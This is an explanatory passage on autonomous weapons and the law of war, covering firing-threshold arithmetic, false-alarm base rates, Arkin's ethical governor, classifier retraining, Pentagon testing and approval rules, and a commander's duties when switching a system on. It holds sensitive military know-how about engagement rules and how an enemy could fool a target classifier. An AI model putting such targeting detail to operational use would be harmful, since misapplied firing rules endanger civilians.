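No sensor can be certain that an object is hostile, so every rule has to accept some chance of error. A simple calculation shows what that involves. Let p be the probability that the target is hostile, Cf the cost of a wrongful shot and Cm the cost of a missed threat. If the ship fires, it does harm only when the target is harmless, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × Cf. If it holds fire, the expected cost is p × Cm. Firing has the lower expected cost when

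p > Cf / (Cf + Cm)

Suppose a missile that gets through would kill 200 sailors. If the object might instead be a light aircraft with two people aboard, the threshold for firing is 2/202, or about 1%. If it might be an airliner with 290 people aboard, the number who died when an American cruiser shot one down in 1988, the threshold is 290/490, or about 59%. The radar and the missile can be the same in both cases; the threshold is higher for the airliner because more people would die by mistake.

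The figure of 200 deaths is also open to argument. Two missiles hit the American frigate Stark in 1987 and killed 37 sailors. Using 37 instead of 200 raises the threshold for the possible airliner from 59% to 89%. A second line of defence also raises the threshold. If a close-in gun would stop four out of five missiles that the ship's interceptors had not been fired at, the expected deaths from holding fire would fall from 200 to 40, and the threshold would be 88%. These disagreements are about facts, and better evidence could settle them.

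Evidence cannot settle how to weigh the lives. The calculation gives equal weight to the lives of a sailor and a passenger. A captain who counts the crew's lives double, as many people would expect, will fire at a possible airliner when the probability that it is hostile reaches 42% rather than 59%. One could also include the risk of starting a war in the harm of a wrongful shot, which would raise the threshold, perhaps by a lot.

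The law limits these trade-offs. At a threshold of 1%, the ship would shoot down a light aircraft that was almost certainly harmless, and a court would be unlikely to accept the arithmetic as an excuse. Additional Protocol I requires attackers to verify targets and, in case of doubt, to presume that a person is a civilian. A commander therefore may not fire below some minimum degree of certainty, however many sailors are at risk, but the protocol does not give that minimum as a number. The presumption matters much less for an object that is certainly uncrewed.

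Captains and engineers set speeds and ranges in Aegis, not p itself, but those settings imply a threshold for p, and the formula can be worked backwards from it. If the least suspicious object a rule covers has a 20% chance of being hostile, the rule makes sense only if a missed threat is at least four times as bad as a wrongful shot. The people who wrote the rule may never have considered that ratio.

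Someone nevertheless chose the setting. On Aegis, an inquiry can find out that the board proposed it and the captain approved it. On Phalanx, engineers and officials settled much of the logic decades ago. In either case, the record of a setting need not give the reason for it, and the minimum contents listed in *Battle Orders* do not include a reason. Investigators might learn that the speed limit was 200 metres a second without learning whether anyone had considered helicopters. One sentence beside the setting would be enough to explain it, such as "we accept that we may miss slow drones, because friendly helicopters use this route".

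Some lawyers want software to keep track of this authority. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose registering AI systems, including autonomous weapons, as legal objects tied to identified people. Software would check each act against legal clauses as it happened, and a military mission plan could be one of the legal instruments containing such clauses. The proposal would make it easier to find the person who authorised a rule, but people could still disagree about whether that person had a good reason for choosing 200 rather than 40.

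### Rare threats and false alarms

A weapon can identify objects very accurately and still be wrong in half of its engagements if real threats are rare. Suppose a ship's radar follows 1,000 objects over several weeks, and 10 of them are hostile. The system correctly flags 99% of the hostile objects, wrongly flags 1% of the 990 harmless ones, and engages everything it flags. On average, it will engage 9.9 hostile objects and 9.9 harmless ones.

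The result depends heavily on how many hostile objects there are.

| Hostile objects among 1,000 | Hostile objects engaged | Harmless objects engaged | Share of engagements that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 9% |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 100 | 99 | 9 | 92% |

The software and its error rates are the same in every row, but a setting that is sensible in a war zone with no civilian traffic can be disastrous in a busy strait. In the middle row, a flagged object has a 50% chance of being hostile. That is far above the 1% threshold but below the 59% one, so the ship should hold fire if the object could be an airliner.

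Designers can reduce wrongful engagements by requiring a second check. If it has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent, both checks will wrongly flag only one harmless object in 10,000. The ship then engages 9.8 hostile objects and 0.1 harmless ones, so about 99% of its engagements are correct. This is a good reason to put several conditions in one doctrine statement.

However, the errors are often related. Height and heading may come from the same radar, and a layer of warm air that distorts one measurement may distort the other. An identification signal is more useful because it comes from separate equipment, though it can also fail, and an enemy can imitate it. Multiplying the error rates of related checks makes the weapon seem much safer than it is.

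### Which legal duties can become rules

In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal economist Louis Kaplow distinguishes rules from standards by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while a court or other adjudicator decides afterwards what a standard required in a particular case. Rules usually take more effort to write, because somebody must work out the answers in advance, but standards take more effort to use, both for people trying to work out what they may do and for those who judge them later. People are more likely to follow a rule when they can easily find out how it applies to them.

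Rules that take long to write but little effort to apply suit missile defence well. A ship's board can spend months on a doctrine statement, and the computer can then apply it to every object on the radar with almost no further effort. The work is worthwhile because one attack by a sea-skimming missile looks much like another. A search through a town for enemy fighters differs from house to house, and anyone writing a rule for it would have to foresee most of the differences.

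Kaplow also separates when a law's content is decided from how complex the law is, two things that people debating weapons often confuse. A doctrine statement with forty conditions is more complicated than one with five, but it is still a rule because people settled its content beforehand. Adding conditions can make the rule fit more cases, but it does not enable the computer to judge whether harm is "excessive".

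Someone who programs a weapon to respect a standard is therefore guessing what a court would later decide. The guess may be good, and usually nobody will have reason to question it. But a court will apply the standard rather than the weapon's settings, so proof that the weapon followed those settings will not show that the harm was acceptable.

*Distinction* is easiest to codify when an object's physical features determine its legal status, as they do for an anti-ship missile. It is harder for aircraft, because a military transport and an airliner can fly at the same speed and height. The rule then depends on identification signals and flight routes, and both can be misleading.

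The features a sensor can measure often do not establish whether a person is a lawful target. Sparrow points out that a weapon would have to tell an assault rifle from a metal tube or a folded umbrella. Even if it did, the man with the rifle might not be a fighter, because men in many war zones carry weapons as a matter of honour. A fighter trying to surrender is no longer a lawful target, and a disused tank may be standing in a playground. *Targeting people* (2019), by Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons, uses the term "proxy indicators" for the contours, features or gestures by which such weapons would represent human beings. A better camera can measure these indicators more accurately, but it cannot make them a better guide to who may lawfully be attacked.

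Sparrow thinks autonomous weapons are wrong in principle, but he accepts that confining them to narrow domains may make distinguishing military targets from civilians much easier. That supports treating a gun at sea differently from a robot in a city, even if they run much the same software.

Proportionality is hard to codify even where distinction is not. Sparrow explains that how many civilian deaths an attack may risk depends on what the attack would achieve, whether there is another way to achieve it, and whether the chance will come again. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020), a survey of attempts to program ethics, finds it fundamentally difficult to derive constraints for either distinction or proportionality.

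Officers can still settle some cases in advance. A captain might accept the danger to a fishing boat but order that the automatic mode stay off while a crowded ferry is nearby. This fixes what counts as "excessive" harm for that ship and that week. The definition will be wrong if the missile carries a far more destructive warhead than the captain expected, because much more harm to bystanders might then be lawful. The captain has to foresee which facts could change the balance, and can write conditions only for those the ship can detect.

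Only some *precautions* can be written as rules for the machine. A crew can require confirmation from two sensors before any shot, or require the system to abort if a civilian signal appears. (Scharre watched the simulator crew destroy their own missile in flight.) But the duty is to do whatever is feasible, and that depends on the time available. Two sensors may be all that anyone can manage in 20 seconds. With ten minutes, the same crew could radio the aircraft or send someone to look, so a rule that required only two sensors would not meet the duty. Other precautions come before the computer is on, such as sending the ship by a route that airliners do not use.

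### Arkin's proposal to encode the law of war

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, thinks these difficulties are worth trying to overcome because human soldiers often break the law of war. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, he cites a 2006 survey of American troops in Iraq by the US Army Surgeon General's office. About 10% of soldiers and marines reported mistreating civilians or needlessly damaging their property. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that non-combatants deserved dignity and respect. A robot feels no anger and need not shoot first to protect itself. People under stress also tend to ignore evidence that contradicts what they expect, which a robot need not do. Arkin expects robots to behave better than soldiers, though not perfectly.

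Arkin's group designed software called an ethical governor and built a prototype in simulation. The governor sits between the part of the robot that proposes an attack and the part that carries it out. Each legal constraint is a logical formula with a description in ordinary language. One formula, for instance, forbids an attack on an identified target that is near a cultural landmark. The formulas for the law of war stay in permanent memory, and operators load the formulas for the rules of engagement before each mission.

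When the robot proposes an attack, the governor first checks whether the target identification meets a certainty threshold that people set beforehand. It then checks that no prohibition applies and that at least one of the mission's rules requires lethal force. Finally, it searches the available weapons and firing positions for the combination that would do the least damage. If even that combination would do too much damage relative to the target's importance, the robot holds fire. The governor also shows the operator which constraint stopped an attack.

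The design depends on its first step, because a robot that has mistaken a farmer for a fighter will apply all the later formulas correctly to the wrong facts. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* notes that a satisfied constraint guarantees with mathematical certainty that the system will never reach a particular state. In practice, this guarantee holds only for the world as the software represents it, so a formula about cultural landmarks will not protect a mosque that is missing from the map.

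Arkin lists several problems as unsolved, including turning treaties into a form that machines can use, telling combatants from non-combatants, and making clear who is responsible for what the robot does. The governor's last step, checking whether damage is "too destructive", also requires somebody to have first expressed military importance and civilian harm on the same scale. This is the same value judgement as in the threshold formula, but applied on land, where there are more bystanders.

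Sparrow also questions whether doing better than soldiers is good enough. That standard assumes that what matters is the number of wrongful deaths, but many people think some ways of killing are wrong even if they lead to fewer deaths. The survey covered troops in close contact with a population many of them had come to distrust, so it is weak evidence of how a ship's crew would perform against a cruise missile. Comparing crews and software on the same radar recordings would be better evidence.

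Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, object even to a robot that follows the law perfectly. The law of war permits soldiers to attack legitimate targets but does not oblige them to, so a soldier may spare an enemy who could lawfully be killed. They regard this freedom as essential to human dignity and to humanity in war, and a machine that applies all the force the law allows would remove it.

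Arkin's governor partly meets this objection, since it holds fire unless a mission rule requires an attack. But once such a rule applies, the robot cannot spare anyone out of pity unless its programmers foresaw the circumstances and wrote an exception. This is a serious objection to using the governor against people, but it hardly applies to firing automatically at a missile, which has nobody inside to spare.

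### When the inputs come from a learned classifier

The conditions so far have used quantities such as speed and height, which mean the same thing on every ship. If a condition instead requires a learned classifier's score for "missile" to exceed 0.9, its meaning depends on the examples the network learned from, as with the tank classifier.

The Navy already uses machine learning near this point in the process. Watermolen (2025) reports in *The shield of the fleet* that AI helps Aegis process radar data by filtering out environmental noise to identify possible threats, and that it is especially useful against small drones. Learned software can therefore influence which objects the crew sees and Aegis checks against its doctrine statements, though this does not mean that a network decides when to fire.

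The effect of a rule can then change even though its wording stays the same. Suppose the old network gave a certain type of light aircraft a score of 0.6. Engineers retrain it to catch a new drone of similar size, and the aircraft now scores 0.92. The doctrine statement still requires 0.9 and still has the captain's approval, but it now covers this aircraft, though nobody decided that it should. Updates can be frequent in wartime. Defense Daily's *Red Sea Analysis Loop Proves Importance Of Navy Updates Via Over-The-Air Networks* (2025) reports that naval forces in the Red Sea used a feedback loop 55 times in 15 months to make quick tactical and software updates. For the approval to remain meaningful, the captain needs to know which updates affect the classifier and review the rule after each of them.

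The score is also easy to misread as a probability. Suppose engineers trained the network on equal numbers of missiles and harmless objects, and that for those examples a score of 0.9 meant a 90% chance of a missile. But suppose only one object in 100 at sea is a missile. A score of 0.9 then multiplies the odds of a missile by nine, from 1:99 to 9:99, which is a probability of about 8%. A captain who believed it was 90% would fire at a possible airliner when the formula called for far more certainty.

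An enemy can exploit either kind of rule. If the speed condition is 200 metres a second, a missile flying at 190 won't meet it, but the crew can see that weakness by reading the rule. A network's weaknesses are harder to see. In 2018 Scharre thought it would be extremely irresponsible to use deep neural networks for autonomous targeting, because an enemy could create images that fooled them. Networks have improved a lot since then, so his warning may now be too strong.

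Language models can apply rules written in ordinary words. *Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (2026) gives a model ten rules of engagement for a simulated checkpoint. These rules include hostile intent, which was lost in the Aegis setting. One forbids lethal force unless sensor evidence confirms hostile intent. Another requires defensive monitoring if intent is ambiguous.

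This weakens the old objection that software can apply only rules, since a language model can usefully apply a word like "ambiguous". In Kaplow's terms, the officers have given the machine a standard, whose content is determined only when the model applies it. The officers know exactly what they wrote, but to find out whether the model will classify a driver who reverses away from the barrier as hostile, ambiguous or merely frightened, they have to test it on that case, and then test it again with a different car, at night and in the rain.

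## Testing, legal review and approval before use

Before a crew can rely on a rule in a weapon, someone has to find out how the weapon applies it. Suppose the US Navy orders a new ship's gun with a learned classifier that recognises small attack drones. Engineers, testers, lawyers and officials must all approve the gun before a sailor may switch it on. Most of the rules they follow are in the US Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023).

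### From specification to fielding

The work starts with a specification, which sets out what the gun must do in terms that somebody can check. A tester can check a requirement to hit 95% of drones of a given size at a given range and hold fire at anything that sends a civilian signal, but "stop attack drones" is too vague to test. A gap in the specification is hard to notice later, because everyone else checks the gun against it.

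In verification, engineers check that the software does what the specification requires. They can read a hand-written firing rule and, if it is simple, prove for example that a gun will never fire above a certain altitude. If the rule depends on a classifier's score, they can prove that the gun holds fire when the score is below 0.9, but not which objects will score 0.9 or higher.

Next, the Navy and its contractor run developmental trials to find and fix faults. In operational trials, ordinary sailors use the finished gun under realistic conditions. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office is independent of the Army, Navy and Air Force, approves the operational test plans for the largest programmes and others the office oversees.

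| Check | Who signs or decides | What record remains |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The service buying the weapon, under the research under secretary's oversight | Written requirements |
| Verification | The service's engineers and the contractor | Code analysis and test logs |
| Trials | The service's testers, with the independent test director for major programmes | Test plans and reports |
| Weapons review | Government lawyers | A legal opinion |
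| Senior approval | Three officials before development and three before fielding | Two approvals, or a note of why the weapon is exempt |
| Fielding | The service, which certifies that operators have had training | Certificates, manuals and procedures |
| Software change | The service, and the senior officials again if the change is large | New test results, sometimes a new approval |

These records also limit what commanders may do later, because the directive requires them to use a weapon only in ways consistent with its testing and approval. If a gun was tested only over open sea, for example, a captain who uses it in a crowded harbour is going beyond what the tests covered.

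The public cannot follow this trail, though an inquiry with the right clearances could. DefenseScoop (2023) asked the Pentagon for months how it was carrying out the senior reviews and received little information.

### Weapons that skip the senior review

Before development of a weapon begins, the officials in a senior review check that its design keeps engagements within the time and area the commander intends and takes account of the risk to anyone who is not a target. Before fielding, they look at the test results, the training and the legal review, and check that somebody will monitor the weapon in service and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it operates in unintended ways.

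The invented gun would probably be exempt from all of this under the exception for supervised weapons that defend crewed ships and bases from sudden or massed attack. The programme office only has to document that the exception applies, once before development and again before fielding. *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (Scharre, 2023) compares this to adding a box to tick. Scharre led the group that drafted the original 2012 directive, which did not require this documentation.

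There is a decent case for the exemption, since navies have used these guns for decades and a crew standing next to one has every reason to switch it off when it malfunctions. But the 2023 text no longer requires anyone to be next to the weapon. As Scharre points out, a networked weapon located elsewhere can now defend a base without senior approval. The exemption also covers supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vessels, whether or not the attack is sudden or massed. The Navy could put Aegis on an uncrewed ship, where the people nearest to a malfunction might be the crew of a passing freighter.

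The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the department for keeping such waivers and for leaving key terms ambiguous. The word "intended" is important because a semi-autonomous weapon is exempt if it has no mode in which the department intends it to act autonomously. A policy on use can therefore be enough to exempt a drone that could act alone, as in Just Security's example of the Altius. The directive also excludes systems that are not weapons, which may include the target-assigning software that CSIS wants it to cover.

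It is hard to say how often the senior review has been used. In 2019, seven years after creating the review, the Pentagon said no weapon had yet needed it, according to Breaking Defense.

### From "ensure" to "sufficient confidence"

The 2012 directive required testing and training to "ensure" that autonomous weapons would work as expected. The 2023 version requires them to "provide sufficient confidence". This is a softer requirement, as Scharre says, but also a more realistic one, since no amount of testing could have met the old wording.

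The new wording leaves somebody to decide how much confidence is sufficient, because the directive gives no number. It makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for setting minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, and explains that minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* adds that the directive has no specific testing protocols for AI. An official in Washington therefore makes much the same value judgement as a captain who sets a threshold for firing, but for every ship that will carry the weapon.

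### What a run of clean trials can prove

Suppose the gun fails in a fraction p of all situations. The chance that it gets through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers usually ask how large p could be before a clean run would be a surprise, meaning that it would happen less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

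| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% |
| 300 | about 1% |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% |
| 30,000 | about 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

A gun that fails 1% of the time has about a 1 in 20 chance of passing 300 trials without a fault, so 300 clean trials are fairly good evidence that a gun's failure rate is below 1%. They are almost no evidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. If the gun fails once during testing, the testers need about 475 trials in total to support "below 1%" with the same confidence.

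A 1% failure rate is excellent if the gun misses one drone in 100, but dangerous if it fires at one harmless aircraft in 100. At that rate, a ship that tracks 50 harmless aircraft a day would shoot at one every other day. At 1 in 10,000, it would shoot at one every 200 days, which is still far too often. The Navy would need 30,000 trials to support even that rate, which would take about 144 years at four live trials a week.

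Wrongful shots are easier to test for than missed threats. A crew can disconnect a ship's automated gun, leave its computer running, and record what the gun would have fired at. Ten ships that each see 50 harmless aircraft a day would collect 30,000 cases in two months. Real attacks are too rare to test the gun this way, so a navy can know much more about how it responds to everyday traffic than about how it responds to an enemy.

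Even a large number of trials can give a misleading upper bound on the failure rate, because the formula assumes that the trials are independent. If the Navy runs 30 trials a day for ten days, and the gun's failures depend mainly on the weather, the 300 trials effectively test it in only ten sets of conditions. The upper bound is then nearer 26% than 1%. This is a practical concern at sea, where weather strongly affects what a radar like that of Aegis detects.

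### An enemy who adapts

The formula also assumes that the trials are a fair sample of what the gun will meet in service. But an enemy, unlike bad weather, looks for the gun's weak points.

Suppose a gun's classifier fails on one drone in 1,000, those with strips of reflective tape along their wings. It has a 74% chance of passing 300 trials without a fault. Once the enemy learns what the tape does and puts it on every drone, the failure rate rises from 0.1% to 100% without any change to the gun. More trials with the original mix of drones might expose the weakness, but they cannot measure the failure rate against an enemy who chooses which drones the gun faces.

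The directive requires tests against "adaptive adversaries". Testers can hire a team to play the enemy and try to beat the gun. If the team fails after a month, that is reassuring, but the result depends on the team's ingenuity as well as the gun's quality, and a real enemy may have years to study a captured gun. The requirement for quick reprogramming seems to be there because some weaknesses will show up only in combat.

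An enemy may also want the gun to fire on the wrong target. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warns that the United States could lose its bases or overflight rights in a host country after friendly fire or civilian deaths, which gives adversaries a reason to trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such incidents. Trials that measure only how many drones get through would not reveal this danger.

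### The dispute over simulation

States will not stage 30,000 live attacks to test a weapon, so they turn to simulation. The American directive calls for testers to use modelling and simulation "whenever feasible" to check changed software, and the draft text in the UN talks refers to "realistic simulations". Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, told those talks in March 2026 that such tests can only indicate how simpler, deterministic weapons will behave. Its *Box IV* (2026) argues that more complex systems could not be reliably tested this way.

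Complexity probably makes a system harder to test than a lack of determinism does. A deterministic system always gives the same output for the same input, and a trained network is usually deterministic too once its training is over. To simulate an attack on a gun like Phalanx, a computer mostly has to reproduce speed, distance and course, which follow well-understood physics. Testing the drone classifier is harder because the computer has to reproduce the radar echo of a wet plastic wing against breaking waves. A small error in that echo can change the classifier's score, and the testers may never notice. After 30,000 runs without a failure, they know that the gun fails less than once in 10,000 times in the simulator, but its failure rate in real use could be higher.

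The coalition is right that a clean record in simulation proves little by itself about a complex weapon, but simulation is still useful for testing such weapons. Engineers can reproduce their live shots in the simulator, and if the results match, they have some reason to trust the simulator for similar conditions. Even an imperfect simulator can produce a failure that testers can then try to reproduce in a live test. They cannot simulate a trick or an atmospheric effect that nobody has thought of.

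### How states review new weapons

Lawyers, like officers, need these test results. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states that have joined it to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon "in some or all circumstances". The United States has not joined the protocol, but its own rules also require a legal review, and the directive requires one for every autonomous weapon, including those exempt from the senior review. The hypothetical gun would therefore need a legal review even if no under secretary reviewed it.

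The treaty leaves each state to decide who does the review and what evidence they need. In the United States, lawyers from the service buying the weapon normally do it. Britain uses military lawyers at a defence ministry centre, while Sweden has a delegation that includes technical and medical experts as well as lawyers. Many parties to the treaty have no known review procedure. A small state that buys a finished weapon abroad may have little evidence beyond the seller's assurances and the results of trials in another country's waters.

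Allies start from different policies on human control. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, compares the American "appropriate levels of human judgment" with Britain's "context-appropriate human involvement". Lawyers from the two countries could read the same test report and reach different conclusions about whether the weapon fits their government's policy.

Few states publish their legal reviews of weapons. No treaty obliges them to, and a useful review describes what a weapon can and cannot do, which could help an enemy. Governments also tend to treat legal advice as confidential, and manufacturers want to protect their designs. One of the few public examples is a 1990 US Army memorandum on open-tipped bullets for snipers. The memorandum could assess the bullet's legality largely from its design and its effects on the body, which are the same wherever a sniper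 uses it.

An autonomous weapon is harder to review because its lawfulness depends so much on where people use it. The drone gun may be lawful in mid-ocean but indiscriminate beside a flying club. A good review would therefore attach operating limits, such as allowing the automatic mode only against uncrewed objects and only away from civilian air routes. Secrecy is a smaller problem than it seems if the captain receives those limits, since the review protects nobody if they stay in a lawyer's file.

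### When the software changes

All of this evidence applies to only one version of the software. After each change, the directive requires testers to check that safety features still work and to run further tests on any new state the system can enter. The largest changes may require repeating the operational trials. A weapon that has been through the senior review needs another if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures come to differ substantially from what the officials approved. Scharre considers this requirement for another review one of the most consequential additions to the directive in 2023.

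"Substantially" is a standard, so someone has to judge whether a change meets it. With a hand-written rule, an engineer can compare the two versions and see that only the maximum range has changed. Retraining a classifier can alter every weight in the network. Strictly, the 300 clean trials of the old network are then not evidence about the new one, although the two may behave almost identically. A sensible compromise is to run all the old recordings through the new network and have people look at every object that crosses the firing threshold. That would catch a light aircraft that retraining had brought within the rule, if the recordings included such an aircraft.

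War makes it much harder for testing to keep up with software changes. Defense Daily counted 55 rounds of quick tactical and software updates in the Red Sea over 15 months, or about one every eight days. Many of these probably had nothing to do with recognising targets, but if every round had changed a classifier and required 300 new trials, the Navy would have had to run 36 trials a day. In practice, a force in that position relies on simulation and recordings, or trusts that the old results still apply.

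### The unfinished revision and the shrinking test office

In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to these rules and a review every year. The 90-day deadline for the update passed on 3 September. As of early December 2026, the Pentagon does not appear to have published a revision, so the 2023 text is still the latest public version. The Pentagon may have finished one without releasing it.

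Gallego feared that a hurried update would compress testing and leave commanders less room for judgement. Congress may limit the Pentagon's discretion. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill that would write the existing review into law and require weapons to keep records of how they selected their targets. It would also create a central record of failures and near misses, which would help testers on one programme learn from another. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, was unsure whether the full Congress would pass the bill. The House committee's version leaves far more to the Pentagon.

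The Senate bill would also make the independent test office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work as expected. In a May 2025 memo, Hegseth cut that office's staff from 94 people to 46. According to Liang, the Pentagon's latest budget request would reduce its funding by two-thirds.

A separate and much smaller office, which teaches the Pentagon's guidelines on responsible AI, had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to an October report by the Government Accountability Office, the congressional watchdog. The office also surveyed officials on ten military AI projects. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that three of the ten officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. The sample is small, at ten of more than 300 projects, and includes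 some that are not weapons and some at an early stage. Still, monitoring after fielding is about the most useful check there is, because enemies adapt.

Hegseth argues that the danger of moving too slowly outweighs that of "imperfect alignment". *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in November 2026 he issued a memo meant to speed up the buying and fielding of counter-drone weapons. He has a point, since a gun protects no one while it spends two more years in trials, and sailors may die without it. But gathering the same evidence in less time would require more testers, and the Pentagon has been cutting them.

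### What the supplier decides

The company that trains the drone gun's classifier makes some of the most important choices about the weapon. It picks and labels the training examples and decides which settings the Navy can adjust. Yet no company representative signs the senior review, and only government employees and service members may sit on the working group that supports it.

Suppliers can also restrict what customers do with their products, and in 2026 this led to a public dispute. On 9 January, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a new policy requiring AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to drop its contract's limits on fully autonomous weapons and on mass surveillance inside the United States. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in a public statement in February that current models were not reliable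 enough to run fully autonomous weapons and would put soldiers and civilians at risk. He did not rule out such weapons in the future.

Pentagon officials replied that they had no interest in mass surveillance or in weapons without human involvement, but said a private company should not dictate how the armed forces operate. They then declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company went to court. Liang calls the Pentagon's actions against a leading American technology firm unprecedented.

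The June memorandum turned the government's position into general policy. Agencies must ensure that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also drop suppliers that repeatedly act against this policy, although they can grant temporary exceptions.

Part of this is hard to object to, since no navy could accept a gun that its maker can switch off during an attack. The ban on unapproved modifications also keeps test results valid, because an unannounced update would leave the crew fighting with a weapon that nobody had tested. A limit written into a contract is different because the Pentagon knows about it before signing and can buy from someone else.

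Anthropic's stated reason concerned evidence, while the Pentagon's concerned authority. A company that has watched its model fail may know things that the testers do not, but voters can remove a government and cannot remove a supplier. The government could address both concerns by requiring suppliers to disclose every failure they know of and leaving the decision to officials who have read the list and signed the approval. This would work only if someone could later check what those officials had read. While approvals remain secret and the independent test office loses staff, a supplier's public refusal is one of the few warnings outsiders receive.

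## The commander's decision to switch the system on

An automatic gun does not fire on its own until a commander turns on its automatic mode. Unlike the engineers and lawyers who tested and approved the gun, the commander knows where and when it will be used, and is often the last person to make a real choice before it fires. Many lawyers therefore consider activation the most legally important human act.

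### Why the law looks to activation

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I places its main duties of precaution on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". (For fighting at sea or in the air, a separate paragraph requires "all reasonable precautions", which may be slightly less demanding than doing everything feasible.) Since nobody picks an autonomous weapon's target, the person who switches the weapon on is the nearest equivalent to the one who decides upon the attack.

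The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, argues in its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* that people must judge whether an attack is lawful. Once the machine has taken over, they can no longer do so for each target, and at activation the commander does not know what will trigger a strike, or when or where. The ICRC therefore concludes that the commander must be satisfied that every possible strike would be lawful, whatever triggers it, across the whole area and for the whole period, allowing for any reasonably foreseeable change.

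On this view, switching a weapon on can be unlawful in itself. The ICRC gives the example of a commander who sets a weapon to attack a type of troop carrier in a place where civilian vehicles could also trigger it. That would be an indiscriminate attack, and so would switching the weapon on without knowing what else might trigger it.

The commander also cannot offset a bad shot against earlier good ones. The ICRC allows a commander to weigh several strikes together only if they belong to one attack with defined limits, such as a raid on the radars of a single air-defence network. A ship's gun that runs all day and responds to whatever turns up does not meet that condition. If it endangers a fishing boat in the fifth hour, what that shot achieves must justify the danger, regardless of the missiles the gun stopped in the first hour.

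Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, thinks activation is the wrong moment to verify a target. In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), Sari divides the duty to verify into four tasks: gathering information about an object, assessing the information's reliability, deciding what the object is in law, and confirming that this particular object is the one the weapon will hit. A commander can decide in advance that mobile rocket launchers are lawful targets. But nobody can confirm before launch that what a sensor later detects will be a launcher rather than an ice-cream van, so if the weapon selects its own targets, only the weapon can confirm this.

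For the Harpy, an Israeli drone that hunts radars, people decided that active hostile radars are military targets, compiled a library of their signals and set how close a match must be. The drone then gathers signals, compares them with the library and selects a radar to destroy. Sari argues that if machines may never make any part of a legal determination, the Harpy and every other autonomous weapon must be unlawful. The ICRC does not draw that conclusion, since it wants to ban only some autonomous weapons.

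Sari's argument is strong for weapons that search among mixed objects, but weaker for a gun on the open sea. If missiles are the only fast, low objects that can enter the area, the commander has more or less verified them all in advance by checking the area, much as planners did for the CAPTOR mine. Where civilian and military objects mix and the sensor has to distinguish them, the ICRC would tell the commander to leave the weapon off. Sari would let the machine do the checking, provided that the operator can predict how it will do so and account for it afterwards. Even then, a person has to decide at activation whether the machine can do this reliably enough in that place, so the decision to switch it on remains crucial, although the legal duties continue after it.

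### Stopping an attack that nobody is watching

Article 57 also requires that an attack "be cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent" that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. The article does not specify to whom this must become apparent. A crew cannot avoid the duty by failing to monitor the attack, even though the literal wording would allow it, because the same article requires constant care to spare civilians. The ICRC interprets the requirement as a duty to do everything feasible to cancel or suspend such an attack, and holds that instructions issued in advance are not sufficient precautions on their own.

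How long this duty lasts depends on when the attack begins. If each shot is a new attack that starts when the gun fires, the crew has a second or two to suspend it. According to Sari, the ICRC treats the attack as starting when the weapon is activated, so the duty lasts as long as the weapon is on. This seems the better reading, because with the shorter period the duty would have almost no effect for the weapons where it matters most.

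People cannot examine every target in a missile attack, where an officer may have four seconds to assess a missile, but they can watch the surroundings and easily notice a ferry approaching over twenty minutes. Designers can also build some of the duty into the weapon. The Harpy, for example, breaks off its dive if the radar stops transmitting. Sari suggests programming weapons to disengage whenever an engagement would require a judgement they cannot make, such as when it might damage a civilian object. This is technically the easiest solution, but it would make the weapon much less useful. Handing each such case back to a person would preserve human judgement but lose the speed that was the reason for using the machine.

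A time limit helps when nobody can reach the weapon. The ICRC wants weapons to destroy or neutralise themselves if users cannot monitor and deactivate them.

The commander also cannot use the weapon's speed as an excuse. The ICRC argues that the law may require the commander to choose another feasible weapon or method if it would let a person step in and reduce the harm to civilians. In the earlier calculation, a crew facing a missile at 300 metres a second had 49 seconds to order a shot. A captain who expects only missiles of that speed, and no more than one or two at a time, may therefore have to leave the automatic mode off if civilians are nearby.

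### Six hours over an anchorage

A sound decision to switch the system on can go out of date, as in this invented case. A warship is guarding merchant ships anchored far apart. At 08:00 the captain turns on the automatic mode until 14:00. The system will fire at any object within 40 km that flies faster than 200 metres a second and sends no friendly or civilian signal. The rule has no altitude condition, because intelligence officers expect missiles that dive from a great height. It has no heading condition either, because an attacker could aim at any of the merchant ships.

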